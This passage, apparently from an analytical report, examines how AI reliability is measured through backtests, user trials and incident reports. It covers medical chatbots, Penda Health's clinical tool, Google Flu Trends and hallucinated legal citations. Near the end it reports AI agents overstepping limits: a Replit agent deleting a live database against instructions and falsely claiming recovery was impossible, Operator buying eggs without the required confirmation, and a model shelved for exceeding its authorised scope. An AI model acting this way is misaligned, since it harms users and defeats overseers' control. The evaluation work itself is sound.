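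*DatedGPT* (2026) reached a less reassuring conclusion on a similar task. Its researchers trained twelve models with cut-offs from 2013 to 2024 and tested them on 61,000 sets of daily company headlines. They estimate that look-ahead bias added a statistically significant 0.26 percentage points of return per standard deviation. The two findings may be compatible, because Sharpe ratios are so noisy that comparing two of them could easily miss a small bias. He and colleagues also expect the bias to vary between models and tasks.

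Dated models have to be small, because developers must train a separate one for each cut-off. Those in *DatedGPT* have 1.3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) accepts that date limits reduce performance, and recommends comparing dated models with undated ones of similar size. One of its models was trained on no text from after 1999, which leaves more than 20 years of market history for a fair test. But a small model's failure to predict returns in that period would be weak evidence of what a leading model could have done.

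Dated training also does not fix the older problems. A researcher can still try 100 prompts on a dated model and report the best, or test it only on companies that survived. In the *DatedGPT* backtest, the dated models had a Sharpe ratio of 3.20, which is extremely high, and daily trading on headlines could incur large costs, so the result deserves the same caution as any other backtest. No kind of training can stop a profitable signal from fading once other investors use it.

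### How much live trading can prove

Live trading rules out look-ahead bias, but it produces evidence slowly. To distinguish a strategy from luck at the usual 95% level, an investor needs about

years = (2 / Sharpe ratio)²

That is four years for a Sharpe ratio of 1 and sixteen years for 0.5. The number of trades matters too. If half of all trades would win by chance, it takes nearly 400 independent trades to establish that a trader wins 55% of the time.

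The best-known live contest, Alpha Arena, was far shorter. The company Nof1 ran it for about 17 days in October and November 2025, giving six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency contracts. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max won with a gain of about 22%, while OpenAI's GPT-5 lost more than half its money. Over 17 days, only a strategy with a Sharpe ratio above 9 would be clearly distinguishable from luck. One of the six also had to come first, and if six traders have no skill and their returns have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the winner can be expected to finish about 25 points above the average.

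The losses are somewhat more informative. A trader who makes many trades with borrowed money can reliably lose money to fees, and that habit may show up within weeks. But cryptocurrencies tend to rise and fall together, so even 100 trades in a fortnight may amount to only a few independent bets.

Economic statistics offer a cheaper live test because nobody has to risk money. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) evaluates language models' estimates of economic indicators in real time. But a monthly indicator gives only twelve results a year, and confirming that a model predicts its direction 60% of the time would take about 96 results, or eight years. Testing many indicators at once would be faster if they don't all move together. Developers usually replace a model within a year, so an investor would have to assume that its successor forecasts equally well.

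## Studies of people using the systems

Tests on past records leave out the people who use a model. In practice, a nurse may take the photograph that the model grades, or a patient may decide which symptoms to type, and then somebody decides whether to act on the result. These people and their workplace affect both the model's inputs and whether its answer makes any difference, and they can change after a test.

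### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina, and the damage can cause blindness if it isn't caught early. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes but only about 200 retinal specialists, so Google and the country's health ministry tested a model that detects the damage in photographs of the eye. Models of this kind had matched specialists in earlier tests. One of those tests, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), used 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme, all clear enough to assess.

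Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics. Some nurses had to take photographs in rooms that were too bright, which made the images poor. The system did not grade poor images, so nurses had to try again or refer the patient to a specialist. Slow internet connections also delayed uploads and kept patients waiting.

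A test limited to gradable photographs would miss all these problems. If a model is 95% accurate on the photographs it accepts but rejects one in five, it gives only 76% of patients a correct result. Refusing to grade a blurred photograph is still safer than guessing, but the patient may have to make another trip.

The model itself seems to have stayed accurate in the clinics. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a later study of 7,651 Thai patients, found that it detected sight-threatening disease with 94.7% accuracy. The programme referred 31.5% of the patients to a specialist, some only because their photographs were ungradable or their eyesight was poor. Specialists reviewed every image, so the study doesn't show how well the clinics would have managed without them.

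### The Oxford trial

A chatbot depends even more on its user, who has to describe the problem in words. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,298 people in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student suddenly getting a severe headache, and agreed on the best course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

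Each participant played the patient in one or two scenarios. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used internet search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
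| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone picks the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants with a chatbot named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases, whichever model they used. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies a success rate of no more than 48%. Participants chose the right action in about 43% of cases, and no chatbot group differed significantly from the controls.

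On average, the models in the table named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when they had the full scenario, but in only 69% of conversations with participants. Participants then included one in their own answers at most half as often as the chatbots had mentioned one, so more right answers were lost after the chatbot had given them than before.

Participants were only partly to blame for these results. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions participants named in their answers, 38.7% were on the list, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Someone without medical training has little basis for choosing between meningitis and a migraine when a chatbot has suggested both. The scoring also favoured longer lists, because an answer needed only one relevant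 condition to count as correct, and participants named only 1.33 on average.

Poor communication explains less of the difficulty participants had in choosing an action. Even when given the full scenario, the models chose the right action in only 56% of cases, so a patient who told them everything and followed their advice would still often have done the wrong thing. Llama 3 did not do significantly better alone than with a participant.

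### What the conversations contained

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of these. A doctor would have asked about the missing symptoms, and the chatbots sometimes did. But some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which left little room for other explanations.

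The chatbots also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the participant supplied more detail. In another, it recommended both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line to someone in Britain.

The most worrying example involved bleeding around the brain. According to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax (2026), one participant described a stiff neck, sensitivity to light and the "worst headache ever", and the chatbot correctly sent them to hospital. Another described the same symptoms but called the headache "terrible", and the chatbot told them to lie down in a dark room. The different advice may be due to brittleness or only to variation between runs. Sending each message many times would have shown which.

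Bean and colleagues scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions and found that the scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right.

The researchers also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and their results for each scenario showed no relation to the human results. They were also too consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten attempts ended in the right action or all ten ended in the wrong one. These findings are a reason for caution about other tests with simulated users, including τ-bench and the experiment in which models got lost when instructions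 arrived in pieces.

The trial's participants were not ill and were paid £2.25 to take part, so they may not have acted as real patients would. A frightened patient might try harder to explain the symptoms, or might explain them worse. A real patient can also answer questions about details that a written scenario leaves out.

### Whether newer chatbots would do better

The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024. By the time the trial appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, newer models had superseded all three models tested. One of the researchers addresses this in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, arguing that studies of newer systems suggest the same problems remain.

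That is plausible, but tests without human users can't establish it. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, for example, uses written cases to test a health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Such a test can reveal bad advice, but it can't show whether patients would leave out important symptoms or misread the reply. Newer models might draw out more symptoms by asking better questions, but they might also write longer replies with more possibilities, which patients would be more likely to misread.

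In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur and colleagues (2026) had Google's AMIE system interview patients before urgent-care appointments. Supervisors watched every conversation and never had to stop one, and patients reported high satisfaction. But the study had no control group, and the patients went on to see a doctor, so it provides little evidence about people who rely on a chatbot alone.

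*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) tested an agent, built on Google's Gemini, that takes patients through a fixed series of steps before they see a doctor. Patients who used it reported feeling better prepared than those who used an ordinary chatbot agent. Both groups used a language model, so the study can't show whether either agent was better than an internet search. The result suggests that people get more from a model that leads the conversation, although patients who feel prepared may still not know when to call an ambulance.

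### Clinicians at Penda Health

Some of the most encouraging results come from Penda Health, a company that runs low-cost clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda built a tool called AI Consult into its record-keeping software. When an officer finishes part of the record, such as the diagnosis, the software sends GPT-4o the notes and a summary of local guidelines. A green mark means the model found no problem, yellow offers optional advice, and red interrupts the officer with a warning. The officer makes the final decision.

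Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics run by Penda. Penda randomly gave the AI decision support tool to about half of the clinical officers at each clinic. Doctors who did not know which officers had the tool then rated the notes from 5,666 visits. The error rates below follow from the reductions that the study reports for its main period, March and April 2025.

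| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's history and examination | 28% | 19% |
| Tests ordered | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% |

Officers with the tool made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment than officers without it. But half of the treatments still contained an error, and the doctors often disagreed about what counted as one. Visits also took longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

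Some of the improvement may come from better notes. If an officer asks about a fever but doesn't write down the answer, the raters will think she forgot to ask. A tool that reminds her to record it will remove this apparent error without changing the patient's care. Officers with the tool did write longer notes, which could explain much of the improvement in histories but is a weaker explanation for the fall in wrong prescriptions.

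The benefit also depended on how Penda introduced the tool. During the first month, officers often left red warnings unresolved, and treatment errors were only 4.3% lower than in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Shadowing the officers showed that the tool was often too slow to help, much as slow connections had delayed screening in Thailand. Penda rewrote the software to respond within about three seconds, then coached officers individually and showed them how often they left warnings unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red warning fell to 20%. It stayed at about 40% in the control group, where the software recorded warnings but did not display them. Penda had also adjusted the thresholds to avoid producing many unhelpful alerts, as the first Epic sepsis model had.

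OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, chose the doctors who rated the notes, and took part in the analysis. Seven of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI, and all but one of the others worked for Penda. Random assignment and blind rating protect against some kinds of bias, but a result this favourable to its sponsor needed an independent check.

### Whether the patients got better

Eight days after their visits, 3.8% of the patients whose officers had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. Patient satisfaction is also a poor guide to the quality of care. Patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek help elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones.

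Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, ran a larger test of how the same tool affected patient outcomes. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and followed 9,691 patients from April to July 2025. Three of the 15 authors worked for Penda and none for OpenAI. Experts judged the main outcome, which was treatment failure within 14 days.

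Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, with one clinic supplying 23% of the first group but only 9% of the second. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the tool reduced the odds of failure by 23%. The margin of error ran from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase, so the trial did not establish a benefit, but a useful one remains possible.

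Experts again gave higher ratings to the notes of officers who had the tool, including their diagnoses and treatment plans. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports this finding in its headline, although it was a secondary result. The finding is consistent with the first study but has the same weakness, since the experts were judging written records. Consultations lasted a median of 11 minutes in both groups, so the longer visits seen in the first study may not persist.

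The effect on patients may be small partly because most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway. Michigan Public (2026) quotes a clinician named Njeri, who says the tool led her to refer a child she would otherwise have sent home. Such cases could matter a great deal but be too rare to show up among 9,691 patients.

Another reason is that officers often did not follow good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers followed the advice completely in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the officer's choice was justified in only 28.4%. Users in the Oxford trial also often did not adopt the model's correct answers.

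Encouraging users to follow the model more often would also have risks. A review, *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), describes a study at sixteen Kenyan clinics in which a model gave harmful advice in 7.8% of visits, and clinicians followed it at least partly in 59% of those. They therefore followed harmful advice in about one visit in 22, although no patient came to harm. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered dermatology questions with help from a model that was sometimes wrong. They became more accurate overall but also relied on some of its wrong answers. To get the best results, users must be able to tell good advice from bad, which is harder than either trusting the model or ignoring it.

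### Novices in a laboratory

In practical work, a person who understands an instruction may still be unable to carry it out. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of biology tasks. All could use the internet, and half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The researchers wanted to know whether such models might help an amateur produce a dangerous virus, so the tasks resembled steps in making one.

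Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). This is weak evidence that the models made no difference, because with so few successes the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. People with models did get further in most tasks, reaching 21 of the 22 intermediate steps more often than the control group.

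The models sometimes gave wrong technical details that a novice would struggle to recognise. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows how to handle equipment. However, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The trials differed in other ways too, but the contrast suggests models help more when the answer is the finished work.

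### Why the trials disagree

| Trial | Users | Task | Help around the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | General public | Judge a written scenario | None | Worse at naming conditions, no better at choosing an action |
| Penda, 2025 | Clinical officers | Treat real patients | Automatic checks, local guidelines, coaching | Fewer rated errors, no clear change in recovery |
| Penda, 2026 | Clinical officers | Treat real patients | Same tool | Better-rated notes, no clear change in treatment failure |
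| Laboratory | Novices | Biology experiments | Four hours of training | No clear change in completion, more partial progress |

Penda and one of the Oxford groups both used GPT-4o, so a better model can't explain why Penda's officers improved when the Oxford participants did not. The difference in users is a more likely explanation. A clinical officer examines the patient, knows which findings matter and writes them down in medical language, so the model receives something closer to the full scenarios on which GPT-4o did well in Oxford. Officers can also recognise a bad suggestion more easily.

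*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* supports this explanation. In a randomised trial of 68 students, those who used a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those who didn't. Medical training and prepared cases probably made it easier to give the model the relevant information. The cases were also hard for students working alone, which left a lot of room for improvement with the model. In one case, nobody in the control group found the right diagnosis.

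The form of the advice may matter as much as the user's training. AI Consult checks a decision the officer has already made and points out a particular problem, while the Oxford participants had to start the conversation, keep it going and choose from several suggestions. Penda's results improved after it fixed the software and began coaching officers, which suggests that support matters even with the same model and the same kind of user. But the margins of error for the two periods overlap, and officers had more practice by the second, so the study can't show how much the coaching contributed.

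The trials also compared the models with different alternatives. The Oxford and laboratory control groups could search the internet, which already helps a lot with common symptoms and standard methods. Penda's control group had its usual record system but no second opinion on each decision, so a model could add more there.

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. The clear gains in the Penda study were in doctors' ratings of notes, and the most consistent gains in the laboratory trial were in intermediate steps. Neither study found a clear effect on the final outcome, which was patient recovery at Penda and a finished experiment in the laboratory. Both outcomes were rare, so even a worthwhile benefit would have been hard to detect.

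The Oxford and Penda studies differed in the user, the task and the support, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most. A trial could separate their effects by giving members of the public the same model either as an open chat or as a structured interview that ends in a single recommendation, with a third group using internet search.

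## Incident reports and surveys of deployment

The Oxford and Penda trials kept track of people for whom nothing went wrong. Reports from ordinary use rarely do. A newspaper will write about a customer whom a chatbot misled, but not about the thousands who got a correct answer. The number of failures that become public is

reported failures = uses × failure rate × share of failures reported

and outsiders usually know only the left-hand side. If one failure in ten gets reported, a thousand reports could come from a million uses with a failure rate of 1%, or from 100 million uses with a failure rate of 0.01%.

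A detailed report can still show how a failure came about. Often both people and the model contributed, as when Zillow lost money on houses.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends is an unusually well-documented case because its estimates can be compared with official figures week by week. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, with a delay of one to two weeks. Google launched the service in November 2008 to estimate that share sooner. Its engineers had compared the 50 million most common search queries with the CDC's figures for 2003 to 2007 and kept the 45 that matched best.

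Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, checked the estimates up to March 2013. The original model explained 91% of the weekly variation in the national figures it was built on, but only 64% in later weeks. The worst errors came in spring 2009, when a new strain of flu caused a pandemic, and in the winter of 2012/13. The table gives the share of visits that were for flu-like illness in the peak week.

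| | Spring 2009, official | Spring 2009, Google | Winter 2012/13, official | Winter 2012/13, Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.7% | 1.5% | 6.1% | 10.6% |
| Mid-Atlantic states | 4.9% | 1.4% | 5.7% | 13.0% |
| New York City | 14.3% | 1.4% | 5.9% | 12.7% |

Google rebuilt its flu model after it missed the first wave of the pandemic, using data from the pandemic's first 20 weeks. The new version overestimated the national peak of 2012/13 by 74%. Its estimates still rose and fell with the official figures, explaining 90% of the weekly variation that season. Correlation couldn't reveal the overestimate because, much like AUROC, it ignores scale.

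Google's own explanation, given in *Google Disease Trends* (Copeland, Romano and colleagues, 2013), is that heavy media coverage of flu led more people to search for it. That may have contributed, but one winter's news can't explain why the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from late August 2011. Google had also changed its search engine, which began suggesting extra search terms in 2011 and possible diagnoses for symptoms such as a cough in 2012. Both changes could have increased flu searches without any increase in flu, which would be concept shift caused by Google's own product.

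The failure in 2009 looks more like a shortcut. The engineers had 50 million queries to choose from and only 1,152 data points to match, so a query could fit the data just because it was popular in winter, and many would have. The engineers removed some of these by hand, including searches about high school basketball. A model that relies partly on winter searches will tend to miss a pandemic that begins in spring.

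*Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) is more favorable to Google. It compares Google's errors with those of the CDC's preliminary figures, which were all that officials had at the time. Google's mean squared error was about 2.5 times that of the CDC figures in ordinary seasons and 33 times in 2012/13, but its estimates arrived at least a week earlier. Adjusting them with official figures from the previous three weeks would have reduced the 2012/13 error by 80%. Kandula and Shaman designed this correction with hindsight, but each week's adjustment used only data available at the time, so regular recalibration would probably have prevented the worst of the failure.

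### New York City's business chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions about local rules. The Markup (2024) reported the following March that its advice would have led some of them to break the law. The chatbot's answers included false claims that employers could take a cut of workers' tips and that landlords could refuse tenants with housing vouchers, which help poorer people pay rent.

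The chatbot was also inconsistent. It gave one Markup reporter the right answer about vouchers, but gave the wrong one to ten other staff members who asked the same question. Quartz also asked and got the right answer. Rabanser and colleagues say the ten journalists received different incorrect answers, but The Markup reported that all ten received the same one. If the chatbot had been wrong half the time, the chance of ten wrong answers in a row would have been about one in a thousand, so the wrong answer was probably its usual one at the time.

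A tenants' lawyer asked the chatbot whether New Yorkers could withhold rent if their landlord didn't make repairs, and it gave him a firm no. When reporters repeated his question word for word for a follow-up by The Markup (2024), they got two replies that were very different from his. The chatbot's answers therefore varied between runs, but the cause is unclear. It could be random choice of words or an update to the chatbot in the meantime.

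The case doesn't show that accuracy fell under distribution shift, because without an accuracy figure from before the launch, nobody can tell whether the chatbot got worse in use or had never been accurate. It also can't show how well calibrated the chatbot was, because the chatbot gave no indication of confidence in its answers.

A city spokesperson told Quartz that the chatbot had given thousands of people accurate answers, which could be true even if hundreds of others had received illegal advice. Mayor Eric Adams admitted that the chatbot was "wrong in some areas" but kept it online, according to the Associated Press (2024). His successor, Zohran Mamdani, closed it in early 2026. VICE's *NYC’s New Mayor Is Killing the City’s Faulty, Sketchy Chatbot* quotes him calling it "functionally unusable" and putting its cost at around half a million dollars. The Markup (2026) reported that he also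 presented the closure as one of several savings to help close a $12 billion budget gap.

### Agents that acted without permission

Replit sells an assistant that writes and runs software from a user's description. Rabanser and colleagues recount that in July 2025 it deleted an entire production database, the live data a business runs on, despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. The customer, a software investor, Jason Lemkin, published parts of his exchanges with the assistant. He was able to restore the data, despite a message from the assistant that this was impossible.

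The false claim about recovery was overconfident, though one statement isn't enough to show poor calibration. The deletion doesn't clearly fit any of the six failures. If the agent would have obeyed the instruction on most attempts, the cause was variation between runs. If something unusual in the database triggered the deletion, the cause may have been brittleness or an unfamiliar input. Nobody reran the task from the same starting point, so we can't tell which explanation is right. There is also no evidence of a shortcut or a leaky test in this case.

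Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser, broke a rule with much milder consequences. In early 2025, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked it to find cheap eggs for delivery. It bought some through Instacart for $31.43 without asking him, although OpenAI's safeguards required it to get the user's confirmation before any purchase. Distribution shift is an unlikely explanation, because shopping for eggs is a familiar task. If Operator usually asked, this was variation between runs, but one purchase isn't enough to tell how often it failed to ask.

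Tests give a better idea of how often agents break rules. Rabanser and colleagues found that the median agent did so in about 6% of its test runs. Companies can limit the damage without improving the model. Ordinary code can block a payment until the user clicks a button, or deny an agent access to live data, whether or not the model follows its instructions. After the deletion, Replit began separating its customers' test databases from their live ones.

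### Invented citations in court filings

Language models also invent court decisions, and some lawyers submit them to judges. In Mata v. Avianca, New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research an injury claim against an airline and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the airline challenged the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also invented. The judge fined them $5,000 in June 2023.

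Similar mistakes were still happening three years later. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk found made-up quotations in a draft written by Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented the original decision. In both cases, the lawyers relied on the model to check its own work.

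Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, maintains a database of legal cases involving AI hallucinations. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. He finds them through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. With some exceptions, he includes a case only if a court or tribunal has found or implied that someone relied on invented material, so an opponent's accusation isn't enough (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*).

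The true number of filings with invented material is probably much higher. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) notes that many inventions go unnoticed, that judges don't mention all the ones they notice, and that most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to search. Differences between countries are also hard to interpret. In June 2026, 1,116 of about 1,600 cases came from the United States, but American court records are easier to get. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, reached 100 for the UK alone in October by including suspected cases. Mistakes in the entries seem to matter less. A researcher at Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, reviewed 117 American cases listed as involving lawyers and excluded only three, two because no lawyer was involved and one because it was a duplicate.

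The number of cases seems to be falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by 23 November and was on pace for about 200. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. But late additions could reverse much of the decline. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026, yet Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave a total of 712 in late December. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, about 230 older decisions entered the database late. A 25% increase would bring the third quarter to 470, above the first quarter's current figure. The count would also fall if models made subtler mistakes, such as citing a real case for a point it doesn't support, because fewer people would notice.

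Charlotin told Robert that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered", although he sells a tool that checks citations and so has a commercial interest in saying the opposite. His database can't show how common the problem is, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI.

A controlled test can measure how often a tool makes errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study in which legal research tools that look up sources hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions. These rates don't measure how many legal filings contain invented cases, because the study also counted other errors and a careful lawyer would catch some errors before filing.

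Of the six failures, invented citations are closest to poor calibration, because the model presents a guess in the same form as a fact. Kalai and colleagues would predict them, since most court decisions appear rarely in training data. They can occur without distribution shift, and they don't show whether the model would invent the same case twice.

### Recalls of medical devices

Regulators know how many devices they have authorised, so they can calculate what share have been recalled. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 950 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common reason was an error in diagnosis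 or measurement.

These figures aren't a failure rate for machine learning. A manufacturer may recall a scanner with an AI feature because of a fault in another part, and a recall may require only a software update. The 6.3% is a share of devices, so it doesn't show how many patients received a wrong result. Recall records are especially likely to miss slow losses of accuracy, because a manufacturer won't recall a device for a decline that nobody has measured. The records also leave out software that didn't go through FDA authorisation, such as the first Epic sepsis model. Most of the devices analyse images or signals, so their recalls provide little evidence about generative models.

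### Whether unreliability slows adoption

If unreliability were a serious obstacle, companies might avoid agents or gain little from them. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%.

The share of large firms scaling agents rose by almost half in a year, which suggests that unreliability isn't keeping them away. But it could still limit what they gain. Suppose a task takes an employee 60 minutes, and checking an agent's version takes 20. If the agent is right 80% of the time and the employee redoes the rest, the average time is 20 + 0.2 × 60 = 32 minutes. Raising the agent's accuracy to 99% cuts this to about 21 minutes. Almost all of that is checking, which the firm can stop only if it trusts the agent to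 work alone.

But earnings could also stay flat for reasons unrelated to reliability. Many firms have only just begun to use agents, and must first pay for licences, training and changes to old software. Competition may force them to pass savings on to customers. Some gains may be too small to identify in a large company's accounts, and survey respondents may not know about them. Firms may also limit their use of agents because of confidentiality or legal liability, though liability matters more when errors are common.

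McKinsey's two percentages aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. Comparing tasks within the same firm would be more useful. If unreliability is the main obstacle, agents should spread fastest in tasks where mistakes are easy to catch, such as programming with good automatic tests. But programmers also tend to adopt new software early, which could produce the same pattern.

### A release that OpenAI shelved

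Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Operator's egg purchase was a similar fault, but it was discovered only after customers had the product.

The decision is stronger evidence than the earnings survey because it links a specific failure to a delay. It doesn't show how often the model exceeded its authority, or whether it did so unpredictably on the same task or consistently on certain kinds of task. Only unpredictable failures on the same task would be variation between runs. The delay was short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Without failure rates for both versions, outsiders can't tell whether the company had fixed the fault or decided to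 tolerate it.
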